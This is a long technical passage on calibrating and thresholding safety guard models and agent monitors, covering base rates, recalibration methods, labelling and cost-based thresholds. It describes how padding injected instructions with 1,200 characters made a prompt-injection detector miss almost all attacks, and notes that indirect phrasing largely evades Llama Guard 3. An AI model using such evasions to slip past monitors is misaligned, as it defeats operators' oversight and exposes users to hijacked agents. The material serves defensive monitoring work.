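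Abbasi and colleagues then tested several detectors on AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions. One was a logistic regression whose inputs included which tools the agent had called and the length of the session. Its AUC was 0.879, which would normally count as good ranking. They set its threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data. On the test data, it flagged 77.1% of the attacks and 19.2% of the other sessions.

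From these two rates, they calculated that if 2% of sessions were attacks, precision would be 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for every real one. At a base rate of 0.1%, precision would be 0.0040, or one real attack in 250 alerts. The result for 0.1% is an extrapolation, since they designed their tests for base rates from 1% to 10%.

Another detector, a small neural network that reads the sequence of tool calls, had an AUC of 0.936 and a precision of 0.238 at the 2% base rate. Its recall was lower (68.2%), but it flagged only 4.5% of harmless sessions. Two detectors with similar AUCs can thus differ threefold in precision, because AUC averages over all thresholds, while precision at a low base rate depends on the few thresholds where false positives are rare.

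They also tested AlignmentCheck, Meta's monitor that asks a language model whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request. With Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as the language model, it had an AUC of 0.930 on recorded sessions from another benchmark, AgentDojo, but its precision at a 2% attack rate would be only 0.096. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the estimated precision was 0.320, with a margin of error from 0.203 to 0.591. On AgentDrift, the Claude version's estimated precision was only 0.054.

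### When the texts within a class change

About a quarter of the harmless AgentDrift test sessions were "hard negatives", which are easy to mistake for attacks. The logistic regression flagged 38.7% of these and 11.8% of the ordinary harmless sessions. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would therefore be 0.117 if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if all of them were hard negatives. The published precision of 0.076 reflects the test set's mix of the two.

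The prior-shift formula and the precision formula both assume that the share of harmful texts that get each score stays the same, as does the share of harmless texts, and that only the proportion of harmful to harmless texts changes. If the harmless texts change in a way that shifts their scores, the likelihood ratio changes too, and correcting for the base rate will not give the right answer.

This can happen without any change in the base rate, as with the crime novelists on the chat service. Suppose the guard flags 1% of ordinary harmless prompts and 21% of harmless prompts about fictional murders, and these fictional-murder prompts make up 5% of all harmless prompts. The overall false positive rate is then 2%, as in the earlier tally, and precision is 68%. If a writers' forum recommends the service and the fictional-murder prompts rise to 30% of harmless prompts, the false positive rate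 rises to 7% and precision falls to 38%, even though violations are still 5% of the traffic.

The harmful texts themselves can also change. Górski and colleagues found that the harmful prompts in their benchmark were mostly commands, such as "Write how…", while most of their training texts were statements. Their classifier still ranked the benchmark texts well, but its scores for the harmful ones fell sharply. A score of 0.3 that was weak evidence of harm in the training data might be strong evidence on the new prompts.

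Attackers can cause the same kind of change on purpose. Abbasi and colleagues noticed that the logistic regression relied heavily on how much text the agent's tools returned, and an attacker controls part of that text. Adding 1,200 characters to the planted instructions lowered the regression's recall from 77.1% to 3.3%. Its false positive rate stayed at 19.2%, so a flagged session would be less likely to be an attack (about 0.35%) than an average session (the 2% base rate). They tested only the effect on the scores, not whether the longer instructions would still hijack an agent.

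Ordinary changes in a business can be just as disruptive. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names to simulate tools the detector had never seen, the regression's false positive rate rose from 19.2% to 65.7%. When they left one domain, such as email or banking, out of training and tested on it, the rate was between 50% and 72%. They advise security teams to check a threshold on their own traffic before relying on the alerts.

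### Estimating an unknown base rate

To use either formula, an operator has to know the base rate, and the share of texts that the guard flags is a poor substitute for it. Flags come from violations that the guard catches and from harmless texts that it flags by mistake, so

flag rate = recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

Solving for the base rate gives

base rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

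If the guard has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and it flags 1.2% of the service's prompts, the base rate is 0.2/89, or 0.22%. An operator who treated the flag rate as the base rate would overestimate violations more than fivefold.

The estimate is very sensitive to the false positive rate. If that rate is really 1.1%, the estimate halves to 0.11%. If it is 1.2%, there may be no violations. A flag rate below the false positive rate produces a negative estimated base rate, a sign that the guard makes fewer false alarms on this traffic than in the test. Errors in recall matter less. If recall were 60% instead of 90%, the estimate would rise from 0.22% to 0.34%.

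To measure a false positive rate of about 1% to within a tenth of a percentage point, raters would have to check roughly 38,000 harmless texts. Checking 1,000 flagged prompts takes much less work and easily distinguishes a rate of 1% from one of 1.1%, because raters should find about 170 violations in the first case and only about 85 in the second. The operator can then calculate the base rate without the false positive rate, by multiplying the flag rate by the measured precision and dividing by recall. Recall has to be estimated from other data, because the flagged texts don't include the violations that the guard missed.

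Checking texts by hand takes time, and the base rate may change from week to week. In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published a method that needs no new labels, only the scores on the new traffic and the base rate to which those scores are calibrated. It works as follows:

1. Start with the old base rate as the estimate for the new traffic.
2. Correct every text's score with the prior-shift formula, using the current estimate as the new base rate.
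3. Average the corrected scores. The average is the new estimate.
4. Return to step 2 with this estimate, and stop when it no longer changes noticeably.

The average in step 3 is a sensible estimate because the mean of calibrated probabilities equals the share of texts that belong to the class. If the estimate is still too high, the corrected scores are too high, but their average falls below the estimate, so the next round starts from a better estimate. This procedure is an expectation–maximisation algorithm, and it converges to the base rate that makes the observed scores most probable.

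The two-score guard is calibrated at a base rate of 50%. On a new stream, it gives 0.9 to 14% of prompts and 0.1 to the other 86%. The average score is 0.14 × 0.9 + 0.86 × 0.1, or 21.2%, which is the first new estimate of the base rate. With that base rate, the formula turns 0.9 into 0.708 and 0.1 into 0.029, and their average across the stream is 12.4%. The next estimates are 9.2%, 7.6% and 6.7%. After about twenty rounds the estimate settles at 5.0%, and a score of 0.9 then corresponds to a 32% probability of harm. The flag-rate formula gives the same base rate here, since (14 − 10)/(90 − 10) is 5%. When a guard returns many different scores, the iterative method also uses the differences between them, whereas the flag-rate formula uses only which side of the threshold each score falls on.

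The flag-rate formula and the iterative method both work only if the mix of texts within each class stays the same. In the crime novelists example, harmless fiction raises the flag rate from 5.9% to 10.65%. The formula, still using the old false positive rate of 2%, would put the base rate at 11% instead of 5% because it treats the additional false alarms as violations. The iterative method would make the same kind of mistake.

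Abbasi and colleagues tried another adjustment that needed no labels. They used 200 unlabelled sessions from a domain the detector had not seen in training to set the threshold so that the detector raised alerts as often as it had in the original test. This lowered the regression's average false positive rate to between 22% and 31%, which is still too high to be useful. When they assumed a 2% attack rate, the neural network's recall fell to between 12% and 27%.

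The iterative method also requires the original scores to be calibrated. Suppose the two-score guard is overconfident: it makes the same mistakes as before but returns 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 0.9 and 0.1. On the same stream, the estimate would settle at 13% instead of 5%, because a score of 0.99 would count as far stronger evidence than it is. An operator with an overconfident guard therefore has to recalibrate its scores on labelled texts before using them to estimate the base rate.

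## What recalibration can and cannot correct

Recalibration means fitting a function that maps raw scores to observed frequencies, without retraining the classifier. The operator of the chat service would fit the function to some labelled prompts and their scores, then apply it to every new score before comparing the result with the threshold. The methods differ in how flexible the function is and in what they need from the operator, and two of them need no labels.

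### Temperature scaling

The simplest method divides every logit gap by one constant, the temperature T. If T is 2, a gap of 4 becomes 2, and the score falls from 0.982 to 0.881. A temperature above 1 moves all scores towards 0.5, which reduces overconfidence, and one below 1 moves them towards 0 or 1.

Software finds the temperature T by trying values on labelled texts that the guard did not train on and keeping the one with the lowest cross-entropy. Suppose a guard gives every text a logit gap of 8 or −8, and nine in ten of its verdicts are right. The best temperature is then about 3.6, because dividing 8 by 3.6 gives 2.2, the gap for a score of 0.9.

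*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) popularized temperature scaling. The method cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of one network, which sorted pictures into 100 classes, from 16.5% to 1.3%. It beat more flexible methods on images and did about as well as them on text. Guo and colleagues assumed that the labelled examples used for calibration come from the same source as the examples to be scored, which is often untrue for guard models.

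Hu got similar results with general-purpose models, fitting one temperature per model on half of the items and measuring ECE on the other half. The temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, so all six models were overconfident. ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Mistral-7B's, for example, fell from 19.8% to 3.5%. ResponseGuard's drop from 4.3% to 1.5% also came from a single temperature.

Dividing the gap by a positive temperature never changes its sign, so the verdict at a threshold of 0.5 stays the same. At any other threshold, the verdict may change. If the chat service adopts a temperature of 2 and keeps its threshold at 0.9, it will block only prompts with a raw score of at least 0.988.

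Fitting a temperature on a small set of labels can make the scores worse. Mattei and Loureiro prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) that if the guard makes no mistakes on the labelled texts, the cross-entropy keeps falling as T approaches zero, which pushes every score to 0 or 1. The chat service's guard got 959 of 1,000 verdicts right at a threshold of 0.5, so a set of only 50 labelled prompts would have a 12% chance of containing no mistakes. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping T at 1 or above, or adding a little smoothing to the fit.

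They also show that temperature scaling gives the same result whether it starts from the logits or from the probabilities. This matters for hosted moderation services, which return only scores. Liu and colleagues write that their methods do not apply to closed models that do not expose their logits, but an operator can recover the logit gap from a score unless the service has rounded it to exactly 0 or 1.

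### Platt scaling

Temperature scaling cannot move a score across 0.5, because dividing the gap between the two logits by a positive temperature never changes the gap's sign. If a guard's scores are calibrated at a base rate of 50% and the service's base rate is 0.1%, a raw score of 0.9 should become about 0.009, but temperature scaling cannot lower it below 0.5.

Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999, adds a second constant:

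new gap = a × old gap + b

The slope a rescales the gaps as temperature does (a = 1/T), and the intercept b shifts every gap by the same amount. Moving from a base rate of 50% to 0.1% subtracts 6.9 from every gap, so a = 1 and b = −6.9 correct for the change, and a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.001. This is the same correction as the prior-shift formula, but the software estimates the shift from labels, so the operator does not need to know either base rate.

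The slope and intercept can correct overconfidence and a mismatched base rate at once. The overconfident guard that returns 0.99 and 0.01, when 0.9 and 0.1 would be right at a base rate of 50%, needs a slope of 0.48. If the service's base rate is 1%, the guard also needs an intercept of −4.6. A raw score of 0.99 has a logit gap of 4.6. The slope reduces this to 2.2, and the intercept lowers it to −2.4, which is a probability of 8.3%.

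An intercept also helps with a guard that leans towards one verdict. Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged 85% of Hu's benign items, had the highest fitted temperature, 9.0. Temperature scaling lowered its ECE from 36.8% to 11.8%, mainly by moving the scores close to 0.5, but the model still flagged the same 85% of benign items. Its accuracy was only 54%, and ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so its average confidence after scaling was at most about 65%.

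Platt scaling can change verdicts because it may turn a prompt's small positive gap negative. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only method of this linear type that never changes verdicts. This is a drawback for a guard that flags 85% of harmless texts, because those verdicts need to change, although operators sometimes treat it as a reason to prefer temperature scaling.

### Isotonic regression

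Temperature and Platt scaling assume that a straight line relates the old gap to the new one. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of a violation. It fits a step function that never decreases, minimising the squared difference between the steps and the labels. The algorithm sorts the labelled texts by score and starts with each label, 0 or 1, as its own step. Whenever a step is higher than the next, it merges the two into one step at the average of their labels, and it repeats this until no step is higher than the one after it.

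With seven labelled prompts, the result could be:

| Raw score | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label (1 = violation) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fitted value | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The fitted value of 1 at the top rests on a single prompt. Isotonic regression needs many more labels than Platt scaling, especially where violations are rare. It also creates ties. The prompts that scored 0.52 and 0.70 now have the same value, so the operator can no longer set a threshold between them. In a test by Guo and colleagues on two-class film reviews, isotonic regression lowered ECE from 6.6% to 1.65%, and temperature scaling lowered it to 1.84%. On a set of news articles with an ECE of only 0.85%, isotonic regression raised it to 1.15%.

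### Corrections that need no labels

Contextual calibration measures a guard's bias towards one label word and removes it. The operator gives the guard a content-free input, such as a single space or "N/A", and records the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe". For each real text, the operator divides each label's probability by that label's probability for the content-free input, then rescales the two results to add up to 1. This subtracts the difference between the two labels' logits for the content-free input from the same difference for the real text, so it is Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and an intercept set by the content-free input.

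Batch calibration estimates the bias from real traffic. The operator runs the guard on a batch of unlabelled texts, averages the probability of each label, and divides each text's probabilities by these averages instead. A text whose score is close to the batch average therefore ends up close to 0.5. Suppose the chat service's scores are already calibrated and average 0.05, its base rate. Batch calibration would add 2.9 to every gap and turn a correct score of 0.05 into 0.5, because the method in effect assumes that half the batch is unsafe. It would add 6.9 to every gap on a service where one prompt in a thousand is a violation.

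Liu and colleagues point out that both methods were invented to remove bias from a language model's predictions, and that any effect on confidence is a by-product.

### How the methods did on guard models

Liu and colleagues tried temperature scaling, contextual calibration and batch calibration on the nine guards in their study. They had no separate labelled set for each dataset, so they fitted every temperature on XSTest's 450 prompts and used it everywhere. For batch calibration they used each whole test set as the batch. These are the average ECEs over the seven prompt sets:

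| Guard model | No repair | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% | 24.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% | 21.3% |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 22.7% | 22.8% | 21.7% | 29.5% |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 22.0% | 21.7% | 21.8% | 28.7% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 21.3% |

Recalibration brings small gains, and no method is best for every guard. On chatbot responses, temperature scaling lowered the average ECE of eight of the nine guards by 0.5 to 3.3 points, but it raised that of MD-Judge, the best calibrated, from 11.4% to 14.5%. Contextual calibration raised the average ECE of seven of the nine, including MD-Judge's, which rose to 33.3%. On jailbreak prompts, no method brought any guard's ECE below 26%.

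WildGuard's results with contextual calibration vary the most, with an ECE of 0.1% and 0.2% on the two harmful-only sets but 58.7% on OpenAI's. WildGuard gives a blank message a 99.5% probability of "safe", which is a gap of −5.3. The method therefore added 5.3 to every gap, so any prompt that WildGuard had scored above 0.005 now counted as unsafe. In OpenAI's set, 1,158 of the 1,680 prompts (69%) are safe, so flagging everything with full confidence would have given an ECE of 69%.

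Aegis-Guard-Defensive shows the same effect in reverse. It had classified the blank message as unsafe, so the correction lowered its scores. Its ECE fell from 30.2% to 15.6% on OpenAI's set and rose from 50.5% to 58.7% on HarmBench.

Liu and colleagues conclude that contextual calibration works best for prompts, but this conclusion depends on including the two harmful-only sets. Averaged over the other five sets, contextual calibration still helps Llama Guard (from 19.7% to 17.8%) and Aegis-Guard-Defensive (from 19.7% to 15.2%). It makes almost no difference to Llama Guard 3 and Aegis-Guard-Permissive, but makes Llama Guard 2 slightly worse and WildGuard much worse (from 18.1% to 33.7%). An operator without labels can't know in advance which of these cases applies.

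Labels from the same source as the test data helped more than the choice of method. Liu and colleagues also fitted the temperature on 100 examples from WildGuardMix, which supplied one of the test sets. On that set's prompts, this lowered Llama Guard's ECE from 28.6% to 19.9%, compared with 26.0% using the temperature fitted on XSTest. It lowered Llama Guard 3's ECE from 20.5% to 16.4%, whereas the XSTest temperature had barely changed it.

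Even so, an error of 16% to 20% is large, and the missing intercept is a likely reason. Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the unsafe prompts in this set and flagged only 2.4% of the safe ones. At these rates, about 33% of its "safe" verdicts and 7% of its "unsafe" verdicts were wrong. To be calibrated, its confidence needed to average about 67% on "safe" verdicts and 93% on "unsafe" ones, but a single temperature lowers both by the same rule.

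### Calibration during training

Developers can also train a guard to give better-calibrated confidence scores from the start. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trains guard models to score paraphrases of a text consistently and reports better calibration as a side benefit. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) address confidence directly in *UNIGUARD*. They had a language model rewrite each of 1,000 public safety cases in other formats, such as a conversation of several turns or a record of an AI agent using tools, and used these versions to train a guard with 0.6 billion parameters.

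Their calibration loss compares two numbers for each version of a case. The first, c, is the guard's confidence in its own verdict. The second, r, is the average probability that the guard gives to the correct label on other versions of the same case. The loss is

0.2 × (c − r − 0.05)² if c exceeds r by more than 0.05
0.1 × (r − c − 0.05)² if r exceeds c by more than 0.05

and zero otherwise. If the guard is 98% confident about a tool record but gives the correct label only 60% on the conversation version, the loss is 0.022. With the two numbers swapped it is 0.011. Pham and colleagues made the loss asymmetric because an underconfident guard can pass a case to a human, whereas an overconfident one acts on its mistake.

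The calibration loss can be zero even when the guard's verdict is wrong, because c is the guard's confidence in whichever verdict it chose. If the guard is 98% sure of the wrong label on one version and 98% sure of the right label on the others, c equals r, and only the ordinary classification loss corrects the mistake.

The calibration loss nevertheless reduced ECE on three benchmarks with formats or policies that the guard had not seen in training, from 26.4%, 38.1% and 25.4% to 7.9%, 10.0% and 5.9%, while F1 stayed about the same. Temperature scaling gave ECEs of 22.4%, 20.7% and 12.3%, but Pham and colleagues fitted the temperature on their own synthetic data, so these figures partly reflect how poorly a temperature carries over to new formats. They did not try a symmetric version of the loss, so the evidence supports penalising mismatched confidence but gives little indication of whether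 the asymmetry matters.

They then tested deferral, an arrangement in which the guard decides alone only when its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a human or a larger model. They chose the threshold on their own data so that the guard would decide at least 80% of cases, and applied it to the three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Share decided without the loss | Share decided with the loss | F1 on decided cases without | F1 on decided cases with |
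|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 34.1% | 73.3% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| PolicyGuardBench | 41.9% | 78.4% | 79.9% | 67.2% |
| DynaBench | 40.7% | 75.9% | 85.4% | 82.3% |

On unfamiliar data, the threshold would have sent reviewers about three times the planned number of cases without the calibration loss, and close to the planned number with it. But the calibrated guard was wrong more often on the cases it kept, partly because it kept harder ones. The test did not compare the guards at equal workloads, so it does not show which guard's scores better distinguish its mistakes from its correct decisions.

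### Finding enough violations to label

Most of these methods need labelled texts from the service's own traffic, where violations are rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, a thousand random prompts contain about one violation on average, and 37% of such samples contain none. If raters check 3,000 random prompts and find no violations, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the base rate is below about 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, they would have to read about 200,000 prompts to collect 200 violations for a Platt fit, which would take almost 1,700 hours at 30 seconds each.

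A better plan is to sample by score band, labelling a large share of the high-scoring prompts and a small share of the rest. Here is an invented month at a service with a million prompts:

| Score | Prompts | Labelled | Violations found | Weight | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 5,000 | 500 | 60 | 10 | 600 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 15,000 | 500 | 8 | 30 | 240 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 80,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 80 | 80 |
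| Below 0.1 | 900,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 69 | | 920 |

Each labelled prompt's weight is the number of prompts in its band divided by the number labelled in that band. The 3,000 labelled prompts included 69 violations, where a random sample of the same size would have contained about three. Adding up the weights of those violations gives an estimated 920 violations in the month, a base rate of 0.092%. Without the weights, the estimated base rate would be 2.3%.

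The violation rate within a score band needs no weights, so the operator can read each band's recalibrated value directly from the table. For prompts scored 0.9 or above, that value is 12%, regardless of how many the raters checked. Weights matter for any figure that combines bands, such as the base rate, recall or ECE. They also matter for a Platt fit when a straight line doesn't describe the data well, because they make the line fit best where most of the traffic is.

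This works because the operator chose the prompts by score alone. If the operator had instead labelled prompts that users reported, the violations in the sample would be the kind users notice and report, and the frequencies within each band would be wrong too.

The violation rate in the lowest band is still uncertain. Finding no violations in 1,000 prompts is compatible with a rate of up to 0.3%, which would mean 2,700 violations among the band's 900,000 prompts, three times as many as in all the other bands together. The guard scored 65% of all violations at 0.9 or above if the lowest band contains none, but only 17% if it contains 2,700. The operator therefore has a good estimate of how often high-scoring prompts are violations, but a poor one of how many violations the guard misses.

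### No new ranking information

Temperature scaling, Platt scaling with a positive slope and isotonic regression never reverse the order of two texts' scores. A guard model that confuses crime fiction with planned crimes will therefore still confuse them after recalibration, though its scores will be less extreme.

Temperature scaling can leave large differences between models uncorrected. In Hu's results, the language models Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo-2-7B had similar ECEs after scaling, 3.8% and 4.8%. Hu also set aside the half of the items on which each model was least confident, as if to send them to human reviewers. On the remaining half, Qwen2.5-32B was wrong 4.4% of the time and OLMo-2-7B 24.7% of the time. Scaling could not narrow that difference because it did not change how each model ranked the items by confidence.

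Saturated scores are the extreme case. If a reasoning guard returns exactly 1 for every text it flags, and 83% of those texts are violations, recalibration can replace the 1 with 0.83. The new score is calibrated, but it is the same for every flagged text, so the operator still can't set a threshold that separates them.

Software sometimes discards information by rounding scores. If a program stores scores as 16-bit numbers, every logit gap above about 8.3 becomes a score of exactly 1, so gaps of 9 and 14 get the same score. Operators who run their own guard model can avoid this by saving the logits. Rounding can't explain the saturation in every reasoning guard, though. If a guard's logit gaps take only two values, saving the logits recovers no extra information.

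### When the fitted map expires

The intercept reflects the base rate of the traffic used to fit it. Suppose the chat service fitted its map when 1% of prompts were violations, and a wave of attacks raises the share to 10%. A prompt with a recalibrated score of 0.5 then has a 92% chance of being a violation. When the wave ends, the old map is right again, but the operator cannot tell from the scores which period applies.

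Even a tiny change to the guard can have the same effect. Hu asked general-purpose models to answer "(A)" to flag a text and "(B)" to leave it, then swapped the two letters. On a set of moral judgements, Gemma-2-9B flagged 26% of the harmless items and missed 6% of the harmful ones before the swap. Afterwards it flagged 4% and missed 46%. A map fitted before the swap would be badly wrong after it, although the model, the policy and the texts were the same. Rewording the instructions had much less effect on Gemma, but it changed Llama-3.1-8B's false-alarm rate on XSTest from 97% to 49%.

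An operator therefore has to store the recalibration map with the versions of the guard and the prompt template, and refit the map when either changes. With a hosted service, the operator may not learn of a change until they notice that different prompts are being flagged. A few hundred fresh labels on high-scoring prompts each month would be enough to detect most shifts of this size.

### Errors that the average hides

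Recalibration makes the scores right on average over the labelled texts, but they can still be far off for part of the traffic. Suppose 1,000 prompts have a recalibrated score of 0.8, and 800 of them are violations. The 900 English prompts include 747 violations (83%), and the 100 Hindi prompts include 53 (53%). The scores pass an overall calibration test, but a score of 0.8 is 27 points too high for the Hindi prompts.

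Published ECEs hide errors in the same way. Hu reports an ECE of 12.7% for OLMo-2-7B before scaling, but that figure pools seven sets on which the model's ECE ranged from 3.9% to 44.6%. Hu gives no breakdown by group or dialect, so the size of such errors for particular users of these models is unknown. Recalibration can also reduce error on one set and increase it on another. The temperature fitted on XSTest lowered Llama Guard's ECE on XSTest from 20.5% to 9.4% but raised it on OpenAI's prompts from 9.0% to 12.0%.

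One remedy is to fit a separate map for each language. But if topics and user types also have their own maps, a Hindi prompt about medicine from a new user falls under three maps, which may give it different probabilities. In 2018 Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum proposed multicalibration, a stricter standard that allows for overlapping groups. The operator lists the groups that matter and requires the scores to be calibrated within each group as well as overall. In each listed group, about 80% of the prompts that score about 0.8 must be violations.

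The procedure for reaching this standard works on labelled data:

1. Choose a tolerance, for example 5 points.
2. Look for a group and a score level where the share of violations differs from the score by more than the tolerance.
3. Shift the scores of those texts by the difference. In the example, Hindi prompts at 0.8 move to 0.53.
4. Repeat until no such group and level remain.

Shifting one group's scores can disturb the calibration of another group that overlaps with it, but every shift reduces the average squared error on the labelled data, so the process must end. Because the shifts depend on the group as well as the score, they can change the order of texts. For example, a Hindi prompt that scored 0.8 may now rank below an English one that scored 0.7. Unlike a single map, multicalibration can improve ranking, because it uses information about the text that the original score did not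 reflect.

Recalibrating by group corrects scores only for the groups the operator specifies, and it needs labels for each one. With 10 languages, 13 categories and 10 score levels, 100 labels for every combination would come to 130,000. A rare language may not have enough violations to label, so in practice the operator has to choose a few groups where errors would matter most.

### The labels decide the event

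A recalibrated score predicts whatever the labels record, and sets of labels that look interchangeable can produce different calibration maps. Hu checked the benchmark's labels by having two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, relabel 150 items. Overall, the models agreed closely with the published labels (kappas of 0.89 and 0.87). On the 25 items from the Aegis set, they agreed closely with each other (0.91) but less with the published labels (0.68 and 0.61), with each model differing from those labels on four or five items. The sample is small, but a service that used these models as cheap raters would get a different map for such texts than one that used the published labels, and each map would look calibrated against the labels it was fitted to.

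Labels from day-to-day operations can be further from the policy than raters' labels. An operator who has no raters might label a blocked prompt harmless if the user appealed and won, and a violation otherwise. Many wrongly blocked users never appeal, so their prompts are labeled violations. If 20 of every 100 blocked prompts were harmless and a quarter of those users appealed successfully, the recalibration map would be fitted to a violation rate of 95% when the true rate was 80%.

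## What setting a threshold on the score assumes

The chat service blocks prompts that score 0.9 or above, but its operator could as easily have chosen 0.5 or 0.99. One way to choose a threshold is to compare how bad a missed violation is with how bad a false alarm is, which requires knowing how likely each prompt is to be a violation. The operator could instead decide what share of harmless prompts the service may block and set the threshold to match, which requires only scores that rank prompts well.

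### The threshold that follows from the costs

Let p be the probability that a prompt breaks the policy, c_miss the cost of answering a violation and c_fa the cost of blocking a harmless prompt. Answering the prompt has an expected cost of p × c_miss, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_fa. Blocking is cheaper when

p × c_miss > (1 − p) × c_fa

and solving for p gives the threshold:

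p > c_fa / (c_fa + c_miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 1/101, or about 0.0099, and the service should block even a prompt that is 98% likely to be harmless.

The usual source for this rule in machine learning is Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), which derives a more general form that also assigns costs to correct decisions. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so the operator does not have to estimate either mistake's cost in dollars.

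The rule works only if p is a probability for the traffic the guard screens. Suppose the guard's scores are calibrated on a test set where 50% of texts are violations, but only 0.1% of the service's texts are. The operator thinks a miss is 100 times as bad as a wrongly blocked text, and so sets the threshold on the raw score to 0.0099. A raw score of 0.0099 means odds of 1 to 100 in the test set but 1 to 99,900 on the service, so the operator is blocking texts with as little as about one chance in 100,000 of being violations. The raw score that corresponds to a true probability of 0.0099 on this service is 0.909.

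### The price that a threshold implies

The same arithmetic can be used in reverse to work out how bad a false alarm must be, relative to a miss, to justify a given threshold. If the scores were probabilities, blocking at 0.9 would mean that the operator considers a false alarm nine times as bad as a miss, which is an unlikely view for someone who runs a safety filter.

If the score is calibrated at a base rate of 50% but violations make up only 0.1% of a service's texts, a text that just reaches the same 0.9 threshold has odds of 9 to 999, or 1 to 111, of being a violation. Blocking such texts stops 111 harmless ones for each harmful one, so the operator in effect treats one miss as being as bad as 111 false alarms. The table gives the equivalent number of false alarms for other thresholds and base rates, always for a score calibrated at 50%.

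| Threshold on the raw score | Price of a miss in false alarms, base rate 50% | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 99 | 999 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 11 | 111 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1 |

These trade-offs apply to texts right at the threshold. A text that scores 0.99 is a much better candidate for blocking than one that scores 0.9, but precision averages over both. A filter's precision can therefore look acceptable even when nearly all the blocks close to the threshold are mistakes.

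Many people would accept blocking 111 harmless questions to stop one request for help with a poisoning, but few would accept it to stop one insult. The problem is that the operator never chose this ratio, and it changes whenever the base rate does.

### Searching for the cheapest threshold

Elkan also gave advice for uncalibrated scores. Naive Bayes classifiers, an older kind of text classifier that treats each word as separate evidence, tend to return scores that are too close to 0 or 1 but in roughly the right order. For these, Elkan advised experimenting to find the score that corresponds to the desired probability. *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-Sensitive* turns this idea into a general method that uses labelled examples and the costs of the two kinds of mistake to pick the threshold. In its experiments, this method almost always led to lower misclassification costs than applying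 the theoretical threshold directly.

The operator can do the same with the invented month of a million prompts from the discussion of labelling, in which raters' checks implied 920 violations. Counting a false alarm as one unit of cost gives these totals:

| Block prompts that score at least | Violations missed | Harmless prompts blocked | Cost if a miss costs 100 | Cost if a miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
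| 0.9 | 320 | 4,400 | 36,400 | 7,600 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 19,160 | 27,160 | 19,960 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 99,080 | 99,080 | 99,080 |
| (block nothing) | 920 | 0 | 92,000 | 9,200 |

The best threshold is 0.5 if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false positive, and 0.9 if it is 10 times as bad. The formula gives the same thresholds when the operator applies it to the violation rates that raters measured in each score band. Those rates were 12% for scores of 0.9 and above, 1.6% between 0.5 and 0.9, and 0.1% between 0.1 and 0.5. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the formula's limit for blocking a band is a rate of 0.99%, and the top two bands exceed it. If a miss is 10 times as bad, the limit is 9.1%, and only the top band exceeds it.

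The raw scores can be on any scale, but the operator still has to know how often texts near the threshold are violations. The estimate for the middle band rests on eight violations among 500 labelled prompts, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.7% to 3.2%. If the rate is at the lower end of that range, the operator who gives a miss a weight of 100 should not block the band.

### A budget for false alarms

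The second method doesn't need any violating prompts. The operator collects 10,000 harmless prompts from the service, scores them and sorts the scores. For a false-positive budget of 1%, the operator sets the threshold at the 100th-highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so squaring every score would not change which prompts the service blocks.

The sample has to be free of violations, or nearly so. At a base rate of 0.1%, 10,000 random prompts contain about ten violations. If all ten score in the top 100, only 90 harmless prompts reach the threshold, and the real false positive rate is 0.9%, which is close enough to the intended 1%. At a base rate of 1%, there would be about 100 violations, and a very good guard would put most of them in the top 100. The threshold would then fall among the violations' scores, and the service would miss many violations.

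Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, studied four guard models and three detectors that read the chatbot's internal activations. Karne set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. The main findings held when Karne set the thresholds again on a second collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M.

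A budget fixes the number of false alarms but not how much harm the guard catches. Karne took 647 harmful requests and wrote indirect, direct and blunt versions of each, all with the same aim. At a fixed threshold, Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt versions and 15% of the indirect ones. An operator could not have found this gap using harmless logs, since they contain no harmful requests.

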